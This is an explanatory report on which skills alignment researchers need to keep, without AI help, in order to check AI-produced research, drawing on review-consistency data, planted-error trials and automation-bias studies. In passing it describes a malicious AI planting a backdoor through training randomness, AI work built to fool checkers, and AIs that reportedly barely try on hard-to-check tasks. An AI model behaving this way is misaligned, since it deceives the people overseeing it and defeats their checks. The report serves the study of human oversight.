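# Which research skills alignment researchers must keep unassisted to verify AI work

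## What does it mean to verify AI research with a skill kept unassisted?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a given system does. Researchers in the field train models in different ways, test them for behaviour such as lying or sabotage, and argue about what the results imply for more capable systems. AI now does a large part of this work. People still have to catch its mistakes, and it is an open question how much research skill they need to have without AI help to do that.

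In this report, verification, or checking, means establishing whether a piece of research is correct and supports what it claims. Generation means producing the research. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps such as coding, running experiments and writing up results, with little human input between steps.

### One small project, from question to conclusion

In a hypothetical project, a language model sometimes reports to its user that it has finished a task when it has not. A team wants to know whether a new training method reduces this deception. The method trains the model further on examples in which an assistant admits failure.

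Nobody can count deception directly, so the team needs a measurable proxy for it. The team gives the model 100 impossible tasks and counts how often the model claims success. This proxy can mislead the team before anyone has written any code. A model that has learned to report failure after every task will get a perfect score, but it is no more honest than the old model, because it will also tell users that it failed at tasks it completed.

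The next thing to check is the code, which trains the model, gives it the tasks and grades the answers. The script may load the old model instead of the new one. Some of the 100 test tasks may also have ended up in the training examples. This is data leakage (information from the test data reaching the model or method under test), and it can produce a good score from memory alone. An AI may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical research agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it as `scheming_test.py`. The file name reveals the test's purpose to the model under test.

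The run can also go wrong. Suppose it crashes near the end and fourteen answers are missing. If the script treats a missing answer as "no false claim", and the model makes false claims on about 30 percent of the tasks, the count of false claims drops by about four although the model hasn't changed. The team can catch this with a control, a run whose outcome they know in advance if the experiment works as described. For example, they could replace the model with a dummy program that always replies "Done". The count should then be 100, and if it is 86, the fault is in the experiment.

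Suppose all of this went well, and the team counts 30 false claims out of 100 before training and 24 out of 100 after. If the two runs count as independent samples, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the size of the swing that chance alone tends to produce) is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100), or about 6.3 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the 6-point drop. The analysis also needs a baseline, which is a simpler or existing method to compare the new one with. One obvious baseline is a line in the prompt that tells the model to admit failure. If that line alone brings the count down to 22, there is little reason to do the training.

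Finally somebody writes the conclusion: "our method reduces deception in language models". The team tested one model and one kind of false statement, and the model may have recognised the test as a test. Every number in the write-up could be right and that sentence would still claim too much. (This is why the definition of verification asks for two things, correctness and support for the claim.)

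### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Two competent people who look at the script will soon agree on whether it loads the right model, but they may never agree on how much evidence a drop in false claims on impossible tasks provides about honesty in general. Bowkis and colleagues, who build on earlier work by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule. The problematic fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

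Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has disproportionately many fuzzy tasks. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again. The equivalent test in alignment would be whether a deployed model takes harmful actions, but nobody can safely run that test on an advanced system where it could do serious damage. Researchers therefore use proxies, and someone has to judge what they show. Other sciences also make bad judgements, but later work often corrects them. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. The argument concerns systems more capable than today's,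 and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many errors in current AI output are relatively easy to catch.

Tasks that look crisp can also have fuzzy parts. One example is red teaming, in which a tester tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model. An agent doing this has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might bring them out, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. A reader of the finished report sees few of those choices.

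### Being able to work without AI

An unassisted skill is one that a person can exercise correctly without AI help, whether or not they usually do. Keeping such a skill doesn't have to mean doing the work by hand, though people often take it that way. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 publication from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, includes an employee's remark that about five months had passed since they last wrote any code themselves. The remark describes the employee's habit, and we can't tell from it whether they could still find a bug in a training script alone.

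In Anthropic's (2025) interviews with its engineers and researchers, one person who delegates most days described occasionally working without Claude on a problem it could certainly solve, to stay sharp. A researcher can let an agent write every script in the deception project and still have the unassisted skill of debugging, provided they could find the fault in the code themselves if the count looked odd.

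A researcher who has the skill may still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for errors the machine did not flag. In the deception project, a researcher would show the first kind if they read two plainly deceptive-looking transcripts but accepted the automatic grader's label of honest. They would show the second if they never opened the transcripts because the agent's report listed no problems. In either case, the researcher might have caught the error if they had been working unassisted.

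### When a skill is load-bearing

Nobody can keep every skill in practice, so it helps to know which ones matter for verification. Bowkis and colleagues use "load-bearing" for the judgements that a safety assessment depends on. These include how far a result generalises beyond its experimental setting, whether a model has only got better at the metric, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. They expect humans to make most of these judgements in the early stages of automation. Later, agents would make many of them, and human researchers would review the results as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

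A skill can also be called load-bearing if losing it would let through errors that no other available check catches. The test is to compare how many flawed results get through with and without the skill. In an invented example, a group produces 200 results, of which 20 are flawed. Automated tests catch 12 of the flawed results, and a skilled researcher then reads what is left and catches 4 of the other 8. The skill is load-bearing because 4 flawed results get through with it and 8 without it. If no one rejects a sound result by mistake, losing the skill raises the share of flawed results among those the group accepts from 4 in 184 (about 2.2 percent) to 8 in 188 (about 4.3 percent).

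This assumes that the researcher catches errors the tests miss. If a different researcher, working alone, would find 10 of the 20 flaws instead of 4, but all 10 were among the 12 that the tests catch anyway, 8 flawed results would remain with or without that researcher. The skill to measure is therefore how well someone finds the errors that get past every other check, rather than how well they find errors in general.

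It follows that a skill can stop being load-bearing, or become so, while the person who has it stays exactly the same. Better automated checks shrink the remainder. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase, and the company estimates, from a look back at past incidents on its claude.ai service, that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before release. If that estimate is right, engineers who are good at spotting that third have become less necessary, and the other two thirds still need someone or something else. (These were bugs in a product. Nobody should assume that the fraction is the same for flaws in research.)

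Automation bias complicates the subtraction, because the share of flaws the researcher catches may depend on the tests. A researcher who relaxes after seeing the tests pass might catch 2 of the 8 flawed results instead of 4, leaving 6 even though the skill is intact. The count also gives every flaw equal weight, but one wrong result about whether a model is safe to release could matter more than the other 19 together.

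### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, and nearly all of them are self-reported. The company said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the codebase while engineers spent more time directing and reviewing, according to the company's stock-market filing as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

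Those two numbers are not comparable enough to show a ten-point rise. The June figure counts lines merged to production, and a footnote to it gives an earlier estimate by Anthropic's leadership of 90 percent or more, which included scripts and experimental code. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the filing does not define a "contribution". It also does not make clear how much of the code reaches production without human changes. Anthropic warns in the filing that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. The company also sells Claude as a programming tool, so a high number helps its marketing.

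Code is only one part of research, and Anthropic has built an index of AI involvement across all its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale it uses, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic placed 26 percent of the work at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February, and over 90 percent at AL3 or above. It found no area of the work at AL5. The company based these ratings on its own reading of internal records such as Slack messages.

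The only outside assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The article also reports that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as an assistant. The estimate is evidence about pace, not about the share of work that AI does. Others would also find it hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

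None of these percentages is for alignment research alone. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, so the company-wide figures could look much the same whatever happened in alignment. The nearest thing to direct evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude-based agents worked on an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance by itself and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and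 written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents did very well on the crisp task of raising the score, but the fuzzy question of what the score meant for other models remained open.

### The paradox of supervision

As AI makes research easier to generate, more of the work left for people is verification. Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck, and it counts judging which results to trust among the things people do better than AI for now.

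Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision" in its 2025 study. Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes coding skills that may weaken when people leave the coding to Claude. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to do the tasks independently than about losing the ability to use AI safely for them.

Some colleagues were unmoved. One agreed that their skills were fading but thought they could regain them if needed. Another objected that worrying about lost skills assumes programming will someday go back to how it was, which they did not expect. This objection seems fair when applied to writing code, since being slow at it does little harm if nobody will write code by hand again. But the paradox is about verification, where the objection holds only if people can check code they could no longer write, or if some other check replaces theirs.

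The paradox rests on two factual claims, that supervising AI takes these skills and that using AI erodes them. Anthropic's interviews can illustrate both claims but can't show whether either is true. If both are true of a skill that verification depends on, its loss would be hard to notice. In the invented example, the group finds 16 flaws in its 200 results while the researcher has the skill, 12 through tests and 4 through reading. Once the researcher loses the skill, the group finds only the 12 that the tests catch. Anyone tracking the number of flaws found would see it fall by a quarter and could easily conclude that the research had improved.

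## Is research easier to check than to produce?

Alignment researchers often say that evaluation is easier than generation. If that holds for their own field, they could let many skills fade and still supervise AI, because they would recognise good work that they could no longer do. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for the principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted to build AI systems that do alignment research and have people concentrate on evaluating the results, which makes sense only if evaluating research takes less effort than doing it.

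### Leike's case

One of his examples comes from computer science. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. Problems like this belong to a class called NP, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems no computer can solve quickly, which would make those problems easier to check than to solve in this precise sense.

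The other examples are less formal. Sports competitions depend on most spectators being able to tell who is ahead without being able to play as well as the athletes. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Companies spend far less time judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it, and Leike reasons that if those judgements were worthless, firms that skipped them would outcompete the rest. He also mentions an exception, nutritional supplements. Few buyers can test them, since that takes laboratory equipment, and the market is often full of supplements that don't contain what the label promises.

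Leike's evidence about research itself comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes at least a few months of full-time work, which he puts at more than 1,000 hours. Reviewing it takes 12 hours in total if four reviewers spend three hours each. Yet two committees that judge the same papers separately agree on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94 percent of decisions about which papers deserve a talk or a spotlight. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate, given how little effort goes into reviewing.

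He adds an argument that doesn't depend on AI. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good argument against the view that checking is as hard as discovery, but it doesn't show whether the people being convinced must know about as much as the person convincing them.

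Leike doesn't claim that these examples prove the principle for alignment research, and he lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. For instance, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on) in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the code. The last exception is code that nobody can safely run, such as a script that may contain a trojan. Leike concedes that rewriting such a script from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

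### What the NeurIPS experiment measured

NeurIPS first tested the consistency of its reviewing decisions in 2014, when the programme chairs sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0 percent, and so agreed on 77 percent.

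Some of that agreement would happen if the committees tossed coins. When two committees each accept a share *p* of the papers at random, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For an acceptance rate of 25 percent this comes to 62.5 percent, because both committees reject most papers. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

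Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when it is perfect. With a 25 percent acceptance rate, kappa is (0.77 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.39. The committees actually accepted 206 and 195 papers, an average of 22.7 percent, so chance alone would give 64.9 percent agreement and kappa falls to about 0.34. The committees did better than chance, as Leike says, but their agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

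The 94 percent figure is much weaker. If the conference had accepted only talks and spotlights, the two committees would have picked 29 and 25 of the 882 papers, with only 3 in common. Committees picking the same numbers at random would also agree on about 94 percent of the papers, because both would reject nearly all of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) puts the improvement over chance at 3 percent. For the conference as a whole, it reports that about half of the accepted papers would change if the organisers ran the process again.

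Two committees can split on a paper without either making a mistake. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the papers on which committees had differed, 48 percent of responses called the paper borderline. If decisions that reviewers had marked as easily reversible don't count as disagreements, the disagreement rate drops from 23 to 16 percent. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or methodological flaw that the other had missed. Those cases matter most for verification, but the organisers did not count them separately.

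Even a high kappa would not show that the committees were right, because both could overlook the same data leakage. If every paper had one correct decision, one committee was wrong in each of the 203 splits, so at least 203 of the 1,764 decisions (11.5 percent) were wrong. The true error rate could be far higher, because the experiment could not measure how often both committees made the same mistake.

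Reviewers also judge more than whether a paper's results are correct. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) separates novelty, significance and validity, where validity means that the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claims. Validity is the closest of the three to what this report means by verification. A reviewer can often form a first opinion of novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure, but validity usually takes more work because the reviewer has to trace the reasoning through the whole paper. The 12 hours of reviewing cover all three, and much of the 1,000 hours went into running experiments that the reviewers do not repeat. NeurIPS reviewing is therefore decent evidence that experts can quickly sort papers better than chance, but poor evidence that they can tell that quickly whether the results are correct.

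### Which tasks are easy to verify

The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the gap between solving and checking varies from task to task. Checking a sudoku takes far less time than solving it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and Wei thinks that for some data-processing programs, following someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. Checking can also take much longer. A person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

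Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify in this sense:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a checker can judge a solution in seconds;
- it can judge many solutions at once;
- its verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- it can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

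The hypothetical deception project from the previous section shows why the fourth property is the difficult one for alignment. A script can count false claims of success across thousands of answers in seconds and rank models by the count. But the count is only a proxy for honesty, and a developer could train an AI to score very well on it without making the AI more honest.

If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest on the work that people least need to check by hand, leaving the rest to human checkers. In line with this, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current AIs seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks that no program can grade. This is one researcher's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the work that is hardest to check may also contain more problems.

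Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a competition maths problem with an answer key, and a programmer with enough good test cases can judge a solution without reading the code. But somebody has to write the key or the tests first, and that person still needs the skill that later users can do without. Someone who doesn't know how a program is likely to fail, for example, will write tests that miss the failure.

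### The program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the argument from NP is close to circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. As an example outside NP, he gives the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But checking whether a given program stops is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method gives the right answer for every program. For example, a program that searches all possible proofs in ordinary arithmetic until it finds a proof that 0 = 1 will stop only if arithmetic contradicts itself.

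Defenders of the principle sensibly reply that nobody has to accept the awkward program. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one that measures 6.0000001 inches, you could buy a precision instrument and settle what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains, or you could ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program with a loop they don't understand. The customer only needs to recognise clear cases, and an honest supplier can easily provide one.

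This works less well when the supplier is trying to deceive the customer. A dishonest supplier will send a program that only looks like a clear case, so the customer has no reason to send it back. The same problem can arise without intent to deceive, because training an AI to produce work that people approve of may favour work with flaws they don't notice.

Defenders of the principle also reply that the customer need not find the flaw alone. Another person or an AI critic can point it out, and a flaw is usually much easier to confirm than to find. Someone who claims that a piece of software has a security hole, for example, can demonstrate it by breaking in. In one contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. A defender of the principle looked at some of the entries and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone had pointed it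 out. Sceptics answer that we would rarely notice the examples that are hard to recognise, so the fact that few are known proves little. Defenders think we can still test this by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm once named, then ten hours, then a hundred.

People do seem able to confirm a flaw, usually, once someone has named it. Confirming that there are no flaws is a different task, because one bad input is enough to prove a flaw exists, while proving there are none requires ruling out every bad input, and there are usually too many inputs to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. If a group has an AI name a flaw, fixes it and asks again until the AI finds nothing more, the group knows only that this AI found no more flaws.

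A mathematical proof can cover every input, so the customer could demand one along with the program. But someone must first state in a formal language what the program should do, which can take as much work as writing it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes the same limit in mathematics, where software can check a proof against a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses the problem they meant. A research conclusion is even harder to check this way, since there is usually no formal statement of what it would take for a test to measure honesty.

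The missing guarantee matters more for some uses than for others. If a reviewer catches a reasonable share of flawed papers, it is safe to delegate a lot of ordinary research, but that catch rate is much less reassuring when a developer relies on one result to release a model.

### Less time, less skill, or easy

People who say that evaluation is easier than generation may mean that checking takes less time, that it takes less skill, or that it is easy. One of these can be true without the others. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers needs only primary-school arithmetic, but it saves no time over doing the sum. A proof can be hard to check even though it takes far less time to read than to find, and proofs have about as clear a standard of correctness as any task. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match.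 Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error.

The claim that checking takes less time than research is well supported where people produce the work, but AI changes the comparison. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) cites developers' figures that The AI Scientist, an early system, writes a complete machine learning paper for about $15. Twelve hours of expert reviewing cost far more. Checking may still take a person less time than doing the research, but it now costs more than producing the paper. Ma argues that the effort of writing a paper used to work as a rough filter, since few people would spend months on something worthless, and that AI has weakened this filter without reducing the effort of verification to a comparable degree. Every reader who wants to check a paper still has to reconstruct the argument that its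 author organised once.

This can leave a backlog even when each check is manageable. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checking that remains undone after people have started to rely on a result. In their example, from the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released a long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were still working through it a month later, when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts.

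The claim about skill matters most for deciding which skills to keep, but evidence about time can hide how much skill checking requires. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that an expert may assess in minutes a claim that takes a novice days, or that a researcher from another field cannot assess at all. The three hours in Leike's NeurIPS estimate are spent by people who already know the field. Checking may be faster than producing only because the reviewer has spent years acquiring the skill.

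Feng and Liu argue that checking takes as much skill as producing, at least for the details of an experiment. A researcher needs the same expertise, they write, to audit a pipeline for data leakage or a wrongly computed metric as to build it. The researcher also needs to know enough statistics to have chosen an analysis in order to judge whether it suits the data. They even think that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct logic that the author already understands from having written it. They argue this from how reviewing works and don't report an experiment of their own that measures it.

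The argument is strongest for a reviewer who only reads the script, because one who can run it can also test it. In the deception project, the dummy program that always replies "Done" exposes the missing answers before anyone reads the grading code. To think of that test, the reviewer needs to know that scripts sometimes mishandle missing answers, even if they couldn't write the grading code themselves.

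Wentworth makes this point more generally. He argues that in most fields, the hard part of expertise is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and that non-experts lack this knowledge. Someone who can't tell good hackers from bad ones can still see whether a particular hack works, but Wentworth says a good programmer also asks whether other people will be able to understand the code and change it later. Similarly, someone new to alignment research could confirm that the count of false claims fell but might not think to ask whether one line in the prompt would have lowered it as much.

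Research is sometimes easier to check than to produce. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and a physics student can learn why general relativity explains the orbit of Mercury without being able to invent the theory. The checker seems not to need the skill of coming up with the idea and trying the approaches that fail, but still needs to know how such work goes wrong. For a researcher who supervises AI, this suggests that inventing new methods unaided may matter less for verification than knowing how experiments fail.

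There may also be ways to reduce the knowledge a checker needs. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of how its claims, evidence and assumptions support each other, so that readers can check one link at a time. The idea comes from mathematics, where breaking a large theorem into small pieces has allowed people who are not expert mathematicians to help verify it. But Ma grants that dividing up an argument takes expert judgement, and that science outside mathematics has no formal proofs to rely on. A reader who checks every link could also miss an assumption that the author left off the map.

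### Leike's view in 2026

Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He was more optimistic than before about aligning current models but reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team's research on supervising AI had focused on them for much of 2025. He counted automated alignment research among those tasks.

He doesn't think this blocks the plan, because parts of the research have a score that AI can work to improve, as in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment. Where no score exists, researchers could write a rubric and refine it until it is hard to game. They could also let models try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and have the models replicate them several times. Replication helps against errors that vary between attempts, but it helps less when the same model makes the same mistake every time, such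 as treating a poor proxy as a good one.

The remaining option is for people to read the work. Leike expects them to understand what an automated researcher of human-level ability is doing, because they are experts in alignment research. He expects current methods to work much less well once models act in ways people can no longer follow. His case for the near term therefore depends on checkers who still have that expertise, which is a stronger requirement than the 2022 slogan suggests. In the same essay, he reports that Claude now writes almost all of the research code and reads most of the transcripts, two tasks that would otherwise help researchers maintain their expertise.

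## Must the checker be able to do the work?

Leike's near-term plan depends on checkers who are experts in alignment research. A direct way to test whether checkers need to be experts is to plant known errors in a piece of work, give it to people with different levels of skill and count the errors each person finds. Nobody seems to have done this with alignment research, but there are experiments with medical reviewers, radiologists, programmers and marketing staff.

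### What qualified reviewers miss

The best-known experiments come from medical journals. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses they found.

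Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, several months apart, with nine major and five minor errors planted in each. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or roughly 30 percent. Reviewers may notice an error and not report it, for instance because they have already found enough to reject the paper. But this probably doesn't explain most of the missing errors, because reviewers who rejected a paper listed more errors than those who didn't.

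Neither trial shows how often the reviewers objected to something that was correct, but *EduPanel* (2026) does. Its researchers planted errors in some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ratings. Most of the work a checker sees may be sound, so even a 10 percent false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than caught errors. In the first section's invented example of 200 results, 20 of them flawed, a checker with these rates would flag about 9 flawed results and 18 sound ones.

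Training the medical reviewers helped a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) found only one trial on detecting errors, with 418 reviewers. Those who took a short course found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, and the others found 2.7. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has low confidence in this result. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, says the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers didn't find more errors by working much longer. They spent about 117 minutes on a paper and the others spent 109, a difference that *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) treats as no effect. A short course is very different from years of research, so the trial doesn't show how much those years help a checker.

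Some studies have found little connection between reviewers' experience and how well they review. *Peer Review*, an overview of journal reviewing, cites a 2007 study in which no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted the quality of someone's reviews. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. But everyone in these studies could already do the kind of work they were reviewing. The results suggest that extra experience adds little among qualified people, but they don't show how an unqualified person would do.

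### When the AI gives the wrong answer

Experience made a much larger difference among radiologists who had help from an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table gives the share of those 40 that each group rated correctly. The last column is a weighted average of the other two.

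| Radiologists | AI right (28 images) | AI wrong (12 images) | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The gap between experts and beginners was less than 3 percentage points when the AI was right and almost 26 when it was wrong. Anyone who tested these radiologists only on images the AI had rated correctly would conclude that a beginner could replace an expert. The overall gap of about 10 points understates how much skill matters for catching the AI's mistakes, and it would shrink further if the AI made fewer of them.

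Even so, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those 12 images wrong. Some of these mistakes may have happened because the images were harder to rate, since the experiment compares images with right and wrong suggestions instead of the same images with and without AI. But the direction of the mistakes suggests that the AI influenced the ratings. When the AI suggested too high a rating, the inexperienced radiologists moved towards that rating significantly more than either of the other groups did.

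Confidence may have been part of the reason. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI a median of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and their own skill a 2. A beginner who sees something wrong in an image but trusts the AI more than their own eyes will give the same answer as one who sees nothing.

Whether people correct an AI's mistakes also depends on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Presumably the errors were just as visible when they took more work to correct, so the effect of effort on automation bias has little to do with skill.

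Not caring about the task may explain some automation bias, but it doesn't explain why the radiologists did badly, since they were experts doing a familiar task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their own work, while five of the nine paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly, which is plausible for the online workers. Haste is not an established explanation either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that some experiments found people relied more on automated systems under time pressure and others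 found they relied less.

### Checking an AI's data analysis

Reading a mammogram takes one judgement about one image, whereas a research result depends on many choices that the reader may never see. An experiment at a large technology company is a closer comparison. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task that the company had used to hire data scientists.

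The task's data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for leaving. Without guidance, the agent constructed the stand-in from the same information that it then used to make predictions. For example, it might count everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a leaver, then train a model to predict leavers from their weekly hours. The model would be almost perfectly accurate, but it would have learned only the 50-hour rule. This is a form of data leakage, and 11 of the 20 participants submitted an analysis that contained it.

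Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported data science skills. Two experts realised that the model they had built was circular, and no novice did. This is weak evidence by itself, because two people picked at random from the 20 would both be experts about 15 percent of the time (8/20 × 7/19). But experts also did better on other measures. Four of seven experts could explain which information their model used, compared with one of ten novices. On a set of questions about what they had built, experts scored 51 percent on average and novices 22 percent.

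Yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the whole task to three sub-agents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reading the final output. Three experts couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although the written instructions stated that it didn't. They could surely understand that sentence, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their failure to answer.

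Looking closely took time, and the participants who understood their work best completed on average only 30 percent of what the task asked for, compared with 76 percent for the rest. A manager who saw only the finished work might have preferred the people who understood it least. Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped either. Those who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

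We can't separate skill from effort in an experiment when participants choose how much to delegate. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) made that choice for their participants in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code. The teams had to reproduce selected results and look for errors in the code. The organisers already knew of errors in each paper. One group of teams worked without AI, another could use ChatGPT freely, and a third had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, the data or the code themselves.

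The teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims. The teams that could use ChatGPT found 0.74. The teams that had to work through ChatGPT couldn't look at the work themselves, and they found 0.23, roughly a seventh as many as the teams without AI. Because assignment was random, differences in skill are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

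The result for the middle group is more surprising, because those teams could read everything. They reproduced results about as often as the teams without AI (91 and 94 percent) and may have found more minor errors, though that difference could be chance. Overreliance on ChatGPT could explain the major errors they missed, but this is far from certain, because the teams in this group that used ChatGPT less found, if anything, fewer errors. The models also date from 2024. A current model would probably find many more errors itself, but we can't infer from that whether the people using it would find more or fewer.

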